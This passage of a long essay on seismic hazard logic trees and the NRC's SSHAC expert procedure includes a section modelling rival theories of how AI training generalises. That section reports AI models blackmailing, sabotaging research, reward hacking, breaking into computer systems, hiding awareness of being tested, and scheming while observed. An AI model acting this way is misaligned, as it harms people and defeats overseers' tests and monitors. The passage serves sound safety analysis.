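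A missing branch can still distort the mean. Ake, of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that failing to capture the uncertainty in the inputs may bias it. If the invented tree left out the high model and split its weight between the other two in proportion to their existing weights, the mean would fall from 32 to 7 per million years.

One argument for using percentiles instead of the mean is that the mean's level of confidence changes with the return period. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report that the mean curve often lies near the median for common shaking and rises to about the 84th percentile for rare shaking. A regulator who always uses the mean accepts this variation without having chosen it. A few extreme branches can also pull the mean up, as Livermore's did. For such cases, Cornell proposed a compromise in 1992, multiplying the median by the ratio of mean to median found in studies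 whose uncertainty is better constrained.

For setting a design level, the bookkeeping argument seems stronger, because a percentile can change when only the labels have changed. The spread is still worth publishing. Marzocchi and colleagues point out that when two sites have the same mean but very different spreads, the next study is more likely to change the mean at the site with the wider spread.

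### The tree as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues reject the interpretation behind the table of end branches. They see a logic tree as only a convenient way to produce the sample of models that Marzocchi and Jordan's test starts from. The branches then do not have to be exclusive and exhaustive, but the individual weights lose their specific meaning as probabilities.

Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, holds that a logic tree's branches and weights together must represent a continuous distribution. A magnitude of 6.5 on one branch, for instance, would then represent all the values near it.

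Marzocchi and colleagues treat the probabilities that the end branches give for one level of shaking as a sample from a wider distribution. They estimate that distribution by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the same weighted mean and variance as the sample. They tried this for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, combining five models of where and how often earthquakes happen with three ground-motion models to make 15 end branches. If the true value is one more draw from the same distribution, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 16 gaps below, between and above the 15 results. Two of those gaps lie outside the range of the results, so the chance that the true value does too is about 13 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the 15 results come from only eight models and are not independent.

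For the invented site, the highest frequency on any branch is 200 per million years, so the tree gives no weight to any higher value. A Beta distribution leaves a 2 per cent chance that the true frequency is higher.

The method still calls for judgement. The logic tree in a 2014 forecast for California produces 7,200 results for each place. In Los Angeles the results fit a Beta distribution very well, but in the northern city of Redding they form two separate humps. Analysts can conclude either that the truth lies in one of the humps, or that the models covered only two extremes and the gap between them should be filled in.

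Grandori and colleagues had already raised a strong objection in 1998, that the results of several models are not a sample of anything because their spread depends on which models someone chose to include. Marzocchi and colleagues require the sample to be unbiased and the weights to account for correlated models. They reply that a formal test can detect a distribution that fails either requirement, though a reactor site will seldom have the data for such a test.

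### An answer that nobody believes

As with the biased coins, no branch on the invented tree predicts its mean of 32 exceedances per million years, a result Zanetti and colleagues call "no one's model". An expert who favours the low model thinks the mean is at least eight times too high, and one who favours the high model thinks it is at least three times too low.

The SSHAC committee had tried to settle the matter by giving intellectual responsibility for the result to the integrator, the person or team that combines the judgements. The integrator does not have to agree with every input, but must be confident that the result represents the views of the informed technical community and be able to defend it.

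Zanetti and colleagues reply that this merges two responsibilities. The integrator can take responsibility for how well the tree represents the experts' views, but not for whether the hazard estimate is right. They see a risk that scientists will lower their standards for a model that will be one branch among many, and that an integrator whose task is to show the full range of opinion will let in models without checking them.

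The NRC's current rules partly address the second worry, because they forbid indefensible models and require the whole team to understand and endorse the finished distribution. The first worry remains, but an expert can reasonably endorse a distribution wider than their own opinion, just as a doctor can accept that colleagues' diagnoses deserve some weight. Such an expert is responsible for the weights, and nobody has to believe that the mean describes the site.

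### Near copies and trees too large to inspect

Suppose a team gives its three ground-motion models equal weights, so the mean rate at the invented site is 49 per million years. The team then adds a fourth model, which is a light revision of the high one, and gives each model a weight of one quarter. The mean rises to 69, although the team has learned almost nothing. If the fourth model had been a revision of the low one, the mean would have fallen to 37.

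Analysts can put two versions of the same model on one branch and split that branch's weight between them. Such copies can be hard to spot because equations that look different may predict nearly the same shaking. Comparing their predictions over the magnitudes and distances that matter at the site can reveal them. Some teams avoid duplicates by scaling a single "backbone" model up and down to represent their uncertainty.

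Trees also grow quickly. Ten nodes with three branches each give 59,049 end branches, and 20 nodes give about 3.5 billion. OpenQuake recommends calculating every path only for trees with at most a few tens of end branches. For larger trees, the program picks paths at random. At each node it uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a branch, so a branch with a weight of 0.3 comes up about 30 per cent of the time.

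Sampling saves computing time but can miss a rare branch that matters. A branch with a weight of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 draws, and if it predicts very strong shaking, the sample may leave out most of the mean. Sampling also does not help a reviewer check whether each combination of choices makes physical sense, since nobody can read all 59,049 of them.

A team can keep the tree readable by finding out early which nodes matter. The NRC has teams build a preliminary tree, calculate how much each part affects the hazard, and then focus on the parts that affect it most. On the invented tree, settling on magnitude 6.5 would lower the mean by 23 per cent, while settling on one ground-motion model could put it anywhere from 2.6 to 130 per million years. Almost all the reviewers' time should therefore go to the ground-motion node.

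## A logic tree for rival theories of how AI training generalises

The ground-motion node dominates many seismic logic trees because it requires the largest extrapolation from what instruments have recorded to what engineers need to know. For an AI system, the corresponding extrapolation is from the situations its training covered to those it will meet in use. Researchers disagree about whether a system carries over a general character, a set of habits that depend on context, a drive towards whatever training rewarded, or aims of its own that it hides while people are watching. Each account has proponents and some evidence, and each implies a different rate of serious misbehaviour, so all four can be branches of a logic tree.

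### A character that carries over

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text teaches the model to imitate many characters, and the later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant does something in training that only a malicious person would do, the model becomes more likely to play a malicious Assistant everywhere.

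This would explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a list of 48 fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Such code suggests a malicious writer when it is planted in a client's software, but not when it is written for teaching.

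*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the idea inside one model, Qwen2.5-14B. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during the harmful training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. These results are good evidence that the training drew on something the model already had, at least in this case.

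The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It looks for a simpler explanation in how similarly the original model already treats the training examples and the test questions.

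Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in staged dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time. Training it on some 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

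The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a human faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The researchers matched their best result with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of these conversations, compared with 85 million of test-like material, and the model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. If training only taught responses to particular situations, training a model to advise users would hardly change what it does when it faces a dilemma itself.

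### Habits that depend on the context

The same study contains evidence for a narrower view. Training on copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training can make matters worse, because the test no longer gives warning of the misbehaviour, most of which remains.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a model can give few or no misaligned answers to standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them harmless and 20 per cent fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Another model, trained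 on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20 per cent insecure code, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions and 22.3 per cent of the time when it had to format its answer as code. A third model, also trained on insecure code, still misbehaved on prompts like these after training on 10,000 further examples of good conduct.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that became worse in the area covered by their aligned training examples. A small Llama model trained on privacy examples reached a misalignment rate of 31.2 per cent on privacy questions, compared with 13 per cent when it was trained on safety examples. A general test could easily miss such a localised problem.

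In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jack Lindsey speaks for the Anthropic team that studies models' internals and is one of the three proponents of the persona model, so this assessment does not come from a rival school.

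Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had seemed more hopeful in *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes methods they found surprisingly effective after trying less effective ones. The paper shows that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, whereas Lindsey's remark is about how often it does. An expert could accept both, and would then give the character account less weight than the paper alone suggests.

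*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence for the optimists. AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and safety researchers worry most about faults that nobody has built a test for.

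### A drive towards whatever was rewarded

Developers now do much of a model's later training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a rule scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, treats this as a selection process in which patterns inside the model gain influence if they cause behaviour that training rewards. When the scoring rule has flaws, a model that pursues the score itself will beat one that does what the developers intended, because it also gains points by exploiting the flaws. "Pursues" here is shorthand for a way of predicting the model's choices, and the post does not claim that the model has anything like a human motive.

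Collecting those undeserved points is known as reward hacking. A coding model might write a program that passes a faulty test but does not work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that misalignment on other evaluations rose when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. The researchers also trained a model on documents teaching that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Telling the model in each training prompt that hacking was acceptable did protect it.

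Those results do not cleanly separate the reward account from the character account. A model might misbehave elsewhere because it has learned to chase scores, or because it has learned to play the character of a cheat. Field evidence is also ambiguous. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed lapses in operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that reinforcement learning had taught to finish the task by any means would behave this way, but so might other models.

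The main argument against this account is that training is never thorough enough to produce a perfect score-seeker. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to the text they first learned from.

### Aims hidden while observed

A system with a long-term aim of its own would have a reason to behave well in training and testing, because misbehaving could lead its developers to retrain or withdraw it. AI safety researchers call good behaviour for this reason scheming. The theoretical case for expecting scheming is that many different long-term aims would produce the same good behaviour in training, so training cannot distinguish them. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems that behave almost identically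 in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards.

There are also arguments against scheming. Working out how good behaviour serves a distant aim takes extra computation, and training may favour models that skip it. A system that never needs its hidden aim during training might lose it. A schemer also has to tell a test from a real opportunity every time, since one mistake could expose it.

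There is little direct evidence. *The behavioral selection model* cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which schemes to protect animal welfare values in certain contexts and rarely schemes otherwise. Yet in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) names that model as a favourite and judges most current models fairly well aligned, but remains very worried about future ones.

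There is better evidence that models could conceal an aim if they had one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Neither finding is evidence that these models have a hidden aim.

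Marks and colleagues allow for this possibility in their own theory. They do not know whether the Assistant's character accounts for all of an AI system's goal-directed behaviour, or whether the underlying network could have goals of its own and play the Assistant to pursue them.

### The tree

Each branch of the tree below predicts how often an AI system commits a serious act during a high-stakes task. In this example, the serious act is breaking into an outside computer system without permission, and a task is high-stakes if the AI has the tools to do so. The weights and rates are illustrative and were not produced by a panel.

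| What training instils | Weight | Rate of the serious act | Weight × rate, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad character | 0.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Context-bound habits | 0.30 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| Drive for reward | 0.15 | 1 in 100 | 1,500 |
| Concealed aims | 0.05 | 1 in 10 | 5,000 |

The mean is 6,805 acts per million tasks, or 0.68 per cent. Of that mean, 73 per cent comes from the concealment branch, which has a twentieth of the weight, and less than a thousandth comes from the character branch, which has half.

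The developer then runs 300 independent tests, each a realistic high-stakes task, and the system passes them all. Bayes' rule updates each account's weight using the chance of a clean record under that account. For the first three rows, that chance is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the rate in the table. For concealed aims, it is 1, on the assumption that the system recognises every test and behaves well in it.

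| What training instils | Chance of 300 clean tests | New weight | New weight × rate, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad character | 99.7% | 0.641 | 6 |
| Context-bound habits | 74% | 0.286 | 286 |
| Drive for reward | 4.9% | 0.009 | 95 |
| Concealed aims | 100% | 0.064 | 6,426 |

The tests cut the weight on a drive for reward from 15 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the mean is still 0.68 per cent, because the reward branch now contributes about 1,400 fewer acts per million tasks and the concealment branch about 1,400 more. The concealment branch gained weight because a system that always passes tests was certain to produce a clean record, while the probability of one over the whole tree was only 78 per cent.

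The two changes cancel almost exactly by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen, but the lack of improvement is not a coincidence. After 3,000 clean tests the mean would be 0.91 per cent, higher than before any testing, because the extra tests remove weight only from accounts that contribute little to it.

### Evidence that would move the mean

The outcome depends on assuming that a concealing system never mistakes a test for real use. If it could not tell the difference at all, it would act in one test out of ten, and 300 clean tests would rule out such a system, lowering the mean to 0.04 per cent.

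A developer who can disguise even a tenth of the tests learns far more than one who runs ten times as many tests that the system recognises. A concealing system that mistook one test in ten for real work, and misbehaved in a tenth of those, would fail 1 per cent of its tests. After 300 clean tests its weight would be 0.3 per cent and the mean about 0.075 per cent.

If the system fails one of the 300 tests, the strict assumption that a concealer never fails gives concealed aims a weight of zero, and the mean estimated risk oddly falls by about half, from 0.68 to 0.32 per cent. If a concealer is instead assumed to fail 1 per cent of tests, the same failure raises the mean to 1.05 per cent, as one would expect. An expert who fills in such a tree should therefore avoid stating any chance as exactly 1.

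Some undisguised tests can distinguish a drive for reward from concealed aims. *The behavioral selection model* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though its developers will then try to train the tendency away. A system protecting a hidden aim declines, but so does a well-behaved one, so a refusal does not rule out the concealment branch of the logic tree.

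Evidence from inside the model could change the weight on the concealed-aims branch. A hypothetical tool might flag 80 per cent of concealing systems and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. If it finds nothing after the 300 clean tests, the weight falls from 6.4 to 1.5 per cent and the mean to 0.19 per cent. If it raises a flag, the weight rises to 35 per cent and the mean to 3.6 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their tool did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Such models are the natural place to measure detection and false-alarm rates, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitors, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

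A developer can also weaken the evidence by retraining a system each time it fails until it passes, because the final system may be good or may have only learned to pass. *The behavioral selection model* warns that this can select for competent schemers if the developer's checks cannot detect them. Three hundred clean tests after such retraining therefore deserve less trust than 300 from a system that passed on the first attempt.

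Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard tests almost perfectly, so a clean record is not evidence against the habits account either if the tests resemble the training and the real tasks do not. In that case, the account's weight would rise from 0.30 to 0.35 instead of falling to 0.29.

### Where the analogy strains

The branches of this tree overlap far more than branches for rival magnitudes of the same fault. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", whole characters that appear only in response to certain cues. This idea combines parts of two accounts. A malicious character might also hide its aims. *The behavioral selection model* allows for a model that pursues reward in one context and schemes in another.

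Musson's reading of a weight as the probability that a model is the best one on the tree partly solves this problem. But a system can combine several models and match none of them. If a system showed good character in nine tasks out of ten and unreliable habits in the tenth, the table's rates would give about one serious act in 9,200 tasks, which is 11 times the rate on the character branch and a ninth of the rate on the habits branch. Experts could avoid some of the overlap by branching on questions with mutually exclusive answers, such as whether the system's rate in real use is close to its rate in tests and, if not, whether the system can tell tests from real use.

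The tree could also be missing a branch. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model left out the effect of a system's own reflection, which could lead the system to aims that its training never selected for.

A second difficulty is that developers keep changing the models whose behaviour experts are trying to predict, whereas a fault under a reactor stays the same while seismologists argue about it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different standards of conduct, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment. Logic-tree weights that suit one model may therefore be wrong for the next, and a record of which experts were right about last year's model is only a partial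 guide to whose predictions to trust now.

The most serious difference is that a ground-motion equation gives a level of shaking, whereas none of the four accounts turns a description of the training into a rate of serious acts. The persona model predicts which way a training example will push a model's behaviour, but not how far. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an equation. It reports that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Getting from predictions about answers to a rate of break-ins would need another step that nobody has worked out.

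Experts also cannot judge the relative merits of the accounts from the literature alone. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported rival explanations of emergent misalignment with different models, data and training set-ups, so the explanations have not been compared under the same conditions. It offers a common benchmark, which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart. Benchmarks like this could help a panel set its weights, but not its rates.

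### What the tree is still good for

Someone who distrusts every number in the table can still use it to see which disagreement most affects the result. An expert who sides with Lindsey over *Teaching Claude Why* might move 0.20 of the weight from broad character to context-bound habits, which would raise the mean from 0.68 to 0.70 per cent. Moving only 0.05 from broad character to concealed aims would raise it to 1.18 per cent. Most of the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 bear on the dispute between character and habits, which barely affects the mean.

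This conclusion also depends on the invented rates. Concealed aims remain the largest contributor as long as a concealing system would commit the serious act in more than 3 per cent of high-stakes tasks. At 1 per cent, the mean before testing would be 0.23 per cent, and most of it would come from the drive for reward, a branch that 300 clean tests can nearly eliminate. Before arguing over whether concealment deserves a weight of 1 or 10 per cent, a panel would therefore do well to ask how often a system with hidden aims would act on them when it had the chance. Such a system might hold back in nearly every task and wait for a single opportunity worth the risk, in which case a rate per task is the wrong quantity to elicit.

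## The SSHAC procedure step by step

The weights in the trees above are illustrative. In a real seismic study, experts set the weights through a fixed sequence of workshops, working meetings and trial calculations. The SSHAC committee outlined this procedure in 1997, and the NRC published the current version in 2018. It has four levels of effort, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants in the United States and several other countries. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked American operators to reassess the earthquake hazard at their sites, and every plant in the country now has a Level 3 study to rely on.

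A study must have five features at any level:

- Everyone who takes part has a defined role.
- The experts evaluate all the data, models and methods that could matter for the hazard at the site.
- They integrate what they learn into a model that captures the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations.
- They document their reasoning fully enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis.
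- Independent reviewers follow the work from start to finish, which the NRC calls participatory peer review.

The NRC thinks that many seismic hazard studies, perhaps most, do not meet these requirements and so do not qualify even as Level 1.

### Who pays, who argues and who judges

The sponsor, such as a utility that runs a reactor, pays for the study and owns the results. Once work begins, the sponsor may announce changes to the schedule or the deliverables but otherwise does not take part, and a project manager keeps it informed of progress.

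Two technical integration teams do the scientific work, one on where and how often earthquakes happen and the other on how the ground shakes. Each has five or more members, who act as evaluator experts and weigh everybody's models, including their own. Resource experts explain a set of data, including its gaps and errors, without arguing for any particular use of it. Proponent experts argue for a model and defend it under questioning. Neither group helps set the final weights.

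The separation between proponents and evaluators matters because a result based on personal opinions depends on whom the sponsor hired. At the invented site with three ground-motion models, suppose the author of the low model gives it a weight of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 between the other two in their original proportions. Shaking then exceeds 0.3 *g* on average 13 times per million years. If the author of the high model does the same for that model, the average is 105, about eight times as high.

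An evaluator has to judge which models an informed colleague could defend with the available evidence, and how well. Two evaluators who disagree about the best model can still make similar judgments about this, so separate groups could reach the comparable results the committee hoped for.

Evaluators have often written one of the competing models themselves. The NRC lets them act as that model's proponent for an announced part of a workshop, provided they become impartial again afterwards. It reports that some have pointed out weaknesses in their own models while in this role, or even proposed dropping them. If a team member keeps taking sides, the team's leader has to remove that person.

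### From the project plan to the closure letter

Suppose a utility commissions a Level 3 study of the invented site. The project manager and a project technical integrator, who coordinates the two teams, start by writing a project plan that explains why the utility chose Level 3, who will do what, and what the engineers need from the results. The engineers have to state, for example, the smallest earthquake to include and the depth in the ground at which they want the shaking calculated. Livermore and EPRI had made different choices of this kind, so it makes sense to settle them at the outset.

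A database manager gathers published papers, earthquake catalogues, maps and unpublished reports, and all the evaluators work from this collection. The teams can also recommend new measurements, such as boreholes at the site. New data sometimes increase the estimated uncertainty by showing that earlier estimates of it were too small.

The first workshop is about data. A hazard analyst, who runs the calculations, shows which questions affect the hazard most. Resource experts then present what they know about those questions, and the teams look for gaps. The second workshop is about models. Proponents of rival models, including controversial ones, debate the models' merits and take questions from the evaluators. The reviewers see the list of speakers in advance and can suggest people the teams have overlooked.

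Next, the teams build their own models, mostly in working meetings. The NRC suggests at least four of these meetings over the whole study, with at least one reviewer observing each. The evaluators test models against observations where they can, then settle the branches and weights. They have to justify every weight and every exclusion of a model that exists in the field.

The hazard analyst then runs the preliminary trees to find which earthquakes and nodes matter most. At the third workshop, the teams present their preliminary models along with these results. The reviewers, who until now have mostly watched and passed their comments to the project's leaders, question the evaluators directly and make them defend their choices. The teams revise the models at another working meeting, then brief the review panel on the final versions before the analyst starts the final calculations. The reviewers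 can raise objections at this briefing, before the teams finish writing up the project.

After commenting on the draft report, the panel issues a closure letter stating whether the project met the requirements of its level and whether the teams adequately defended and documented their technical judgements. The panel does not have to agree with the models or check each weight in detail. The regulator can still reject the study, although the NRC considers this highly unlikely if the teams have followed the procedure properly.

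A weakness in the reviewers' independence is that the sponsor chooses the project manager, who chooses the panel's chair, and the manager and chair choose the other members. To guard against this, the NRC relies on the members' professional standing, a rule that they serve as individuals and not for their employers, and documentation of potential conflicts of interest.

### The biases that the steps should counter

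Psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes when judging uncertain quantities, and much of the procedure is meant to counter them. Overconfidence makes experts state ranges that are too narrow, so the team leader presses them on the limits. Experts also favour models they know well, perhaps because they wrote them or know the author, so the team shares a database and invites proponents of rival models. A good story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and an unstated assumption can shape an estimate unnoticed. To counter both, experts must give their technical reasons in front of people who will question them.

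The NRC advises hazard analysts to disguise early results so that evaluators don't anchor on them, meaning stay too close to a number they have already seen. The analysts do this by dividing every level of shaking by the level in a base case. If the base case at the invented site combines a largest magnitude of 6.5 with the middle ground-motion model, the shaking to expect once in 10,000 years becomes 1. Raising the largest magnitude to 7.0 gives 1.4, while switching to one of the other ground-motion models gives 0.45 or 3.2. The evaluators learn that the choice of ground-motion model matters more than the largest magnitude, but not whether the site looks worse than its neighbours or whether the shaking exceeds what the utility's chosen reactor design can withstand.

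The other rule is that teams should not document their preliminary models in detail in the project report. Experts who have worked hard to write up an early version may be reluctant to change it, even when the third workshop gives them good reason to.

According to the NRC, studies have shown that the most effective remedy for bias is simply to tell experts about it. The NRC cites no such studies, and it describes its own treatment of bias as deliberately simplified. The disguised results are a safer defence because they work even if an expert forgets the warning.

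### Four levels of effort

Every level has the same aim, but higher levels involve more people and more contact between them. In the table, "each half" means either earthquake sources or ground motion.

| Level | Evaluators | Contact with outside experts | Workshops | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | Little or none | None | About two |
| 2 | A small team, or one for each half | One by one, for instance by phone | None required | Two or more |
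| 3 | A team of five or more for each half | At workshops | Three | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, for each half | At workshops | At least three | Four to seven |

In addition to meeting the Level 1 requirements, a Level 2 team must consult outside experts, get their written agreement that it has recorded their views correctly, and run trial calculations before finishing its model. A sponsor who wants more but cannot afford Level 3 can add a workshop or extra reviewers.

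At Level 3, the members of a team debate until they agree on a single tree. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate tree that should itself cover the full range of defensible models. The experts still meet at workshops, but the hardest questioning takes place in separate meetings with a technical facilitator/integrator, who challenges each expert's reasoning but does not evaluate the models. The facilitator then combines the trees into one, often with equal weights, and must be able to justify the weights.

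Level 4 leaves a record of how far the experts differed after seeing the same evidence, whereas a Level 3 team may settle its differences in conversation. Level 4 costs somewhat more because the facilitator has to meet every expert or team separately. The NRC treats the two levels as equally good, and most of its detailed advice now concerns Level 3.

In return for the extra expense of Levels 3 and 4, sponsors get "regulatory assurance", which the NRC defines as confidence that a study has properly considered the field's data, models and methods and has represented the centre, body and range. The NRC expects more participants and more debate to make it likelier that a study will achieve this, with the biggest gain between Levels 2 and 3. Other expected benefits are quicker reviews by regulators and results that remain stable for longer.

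The argument is plausible, but the NRC offers no measurements to support it and calls its own comparison of the levels subjective and based on experience. No test can show that a study has captured the range, so nobody can directly count how often each level succeeds. Regulatory assurance is therefore a judgement about the quality of the process, and a regulator should not read "Level 3" as a measure of the hazard curve's accuracy.

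### Early criticism and lessons from use

A National Academies panel reviewed the committee's original report in 1997. The panel's *Summary and Conclusions* praises the report's central message, that hazard studies improve when organisers choose experts wisely and run their discussions skilfully. The panel also liked the idea of a technical facilitator/integrator, after seeing how it worked in two ground-motion workshops.

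The panel was not sure, however, that experts can assess the views of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. The 2018 guidelines partly avoid this problem by basing the assessment on interpretations that the evidence can support rather than on colleagues' beliefs. A reviewer can check a claim about evidence against the database. But the evaluators still decide which models are defensible, and another team might decide differently.

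The panel also found some of the committee's statistics more sophisticated than the data justified. It had asked the committee to show in detail how earlier studies had led to its recommendations, but the final report cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies. The panel expected the full procedure's cost to limit its use to owners of critical facilities, and it thought the committee should have told everyone else where to find a simpler one. The NRC has since written requirements for Levels 1 and 2, which the committee had described only briefly.

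The panel suggested agreeing on a standard model for the eastern United States, so that each new study would not have to consult experts on ground motion again. Sponsors have since shared work between sites. One Level 3 study, for example, produced a model of earthquake sources for the whole country east of the Rockies. The NRC lets the owner of a single site adapt such a regional model through a Level 2 study.

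By the late 2000s, enough teams had used the higher levels to compare their experience. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, drew on three workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers familiar with hazard studies for nuclear facilities. Hanks and colleagues consider interaction among experts the essential part of the procedure. They also argue that users need some flexibility because every study has its own complications. Updating the hazard at an existing plant, they add, is a very different problem from assessing a new site.

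Flexibility has a drawback, since the committee had blamed differences in procedure for the gap between Livermore and EPRI. In 2018 the NRC responded by setting minimum required steps for each level, while allowing projects to vary details such as the timing of working meetings.

Hanks and colleagues also recommended that sponsors choose the level together with the regulator, so that sponsors can reasonably expect the result to meet the regulator's requirements. The NRC has endorsed this idea, though the sponsor still makes the decision. The NRC suggests weighing the danger the facility poses, the scientific difficulty, public concern, and the time and money available. It also encourages regulators to attend the workshops as observers and to ask questions at the end of each day.

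### Guidance for other questions

A seismic study has to choose between models of a complicated physical process. Many of the NRC's other questions are narrower, such as how often a valve fails to close or how likely an operator is to make a particular mistake. For fields without guidance of their own, NRC staff can now use the agency's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). It builds on the SSHAC procedure and keeps its resource experts, workshops and continuous review.

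The biggest difference is who makes the judgements. Under the 2024 guidance, the proponent experts, typically four to six, study the data, give their own estimates and defend them. Technical integrators then combine the estimates. The panel is meant to be an adequate sample of the technical community, and the result should represent that community's views. The National Academies' doubt is more pressing here because half a dozen people are a small sample of a field.

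The proponents now have to produce numbers, sometimes very small probabilities, so they first receive training in probability and bias and practise on a few questions. The NRC wants some of this training before anyone assembles the data, because a biased selection of data would affect every later step. It is also more sceptical about experts playing several roles, and notes that it is difficult to switch completely from one to another.

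The guidance has no numbered levels. It divides an elicitation into ten steps, and the project team decides how much effort to put into each. In one of three pilot projects, on electrical faults caused by fire, four proponents and four integrators held three workshops with three reviewers. Another, on leaks through valves, used six experts, individual video interviews and a single group meeting. It had no formally appointed reviewer, so a member of the NRC's staff who was also writing the guidance took on that role. Even a Level 1 seismic study now requires much stronger oversight.

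Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, tested how far the procedure can be scaled down. They asked how analysts should estimate the chance that reactor operators need more time for a task than they have. Six unpaid experts, four from the NRC and two from industry, met online for two and a half hours in July 2022. Each had about four minutes to answer each of three questions without interruption, followed by discussion. The experts gave no numerical estimates. The organisers lacked the resources for a trial run, participatory review, or any training beyond a short introduction.

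Coles and colleagues found that phone calls and emails before the meeting were important for making sure everyone understood the questions the same way. The NRC and industry experts answered some questions differently because they use such estimates for different purposes, which gave the organisers a wider range of views. Afterwards, each expert received a written record of the answers to check and correct, and none of the corrections changed the conclusions.

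They conclude that the structure helped to reduce bias at little extra cost. The experiment could not show this because there was no unstructured meeting for comparison. One incident could even be a sign of bias. An industry expert proposed sorting tasks into those with clearly enough time, those with clearly too little and those that need a proper calculation, and the others referred to this scheme for the rest of the workshop. The scheme may simply have been a good idea, but a group anchored on its first speaker would have behaved the same way.

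The organisers did take one precaution against this kind of influence. They consulted two eminent former members of an NRC advisory committee separately by email, partly because their reputations might have swayed the other experts. One of the two warned that experts who start from a single value tend to treat it as the average, and advised asking for the minimum and maximum first.

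## Combining and weighting the experts

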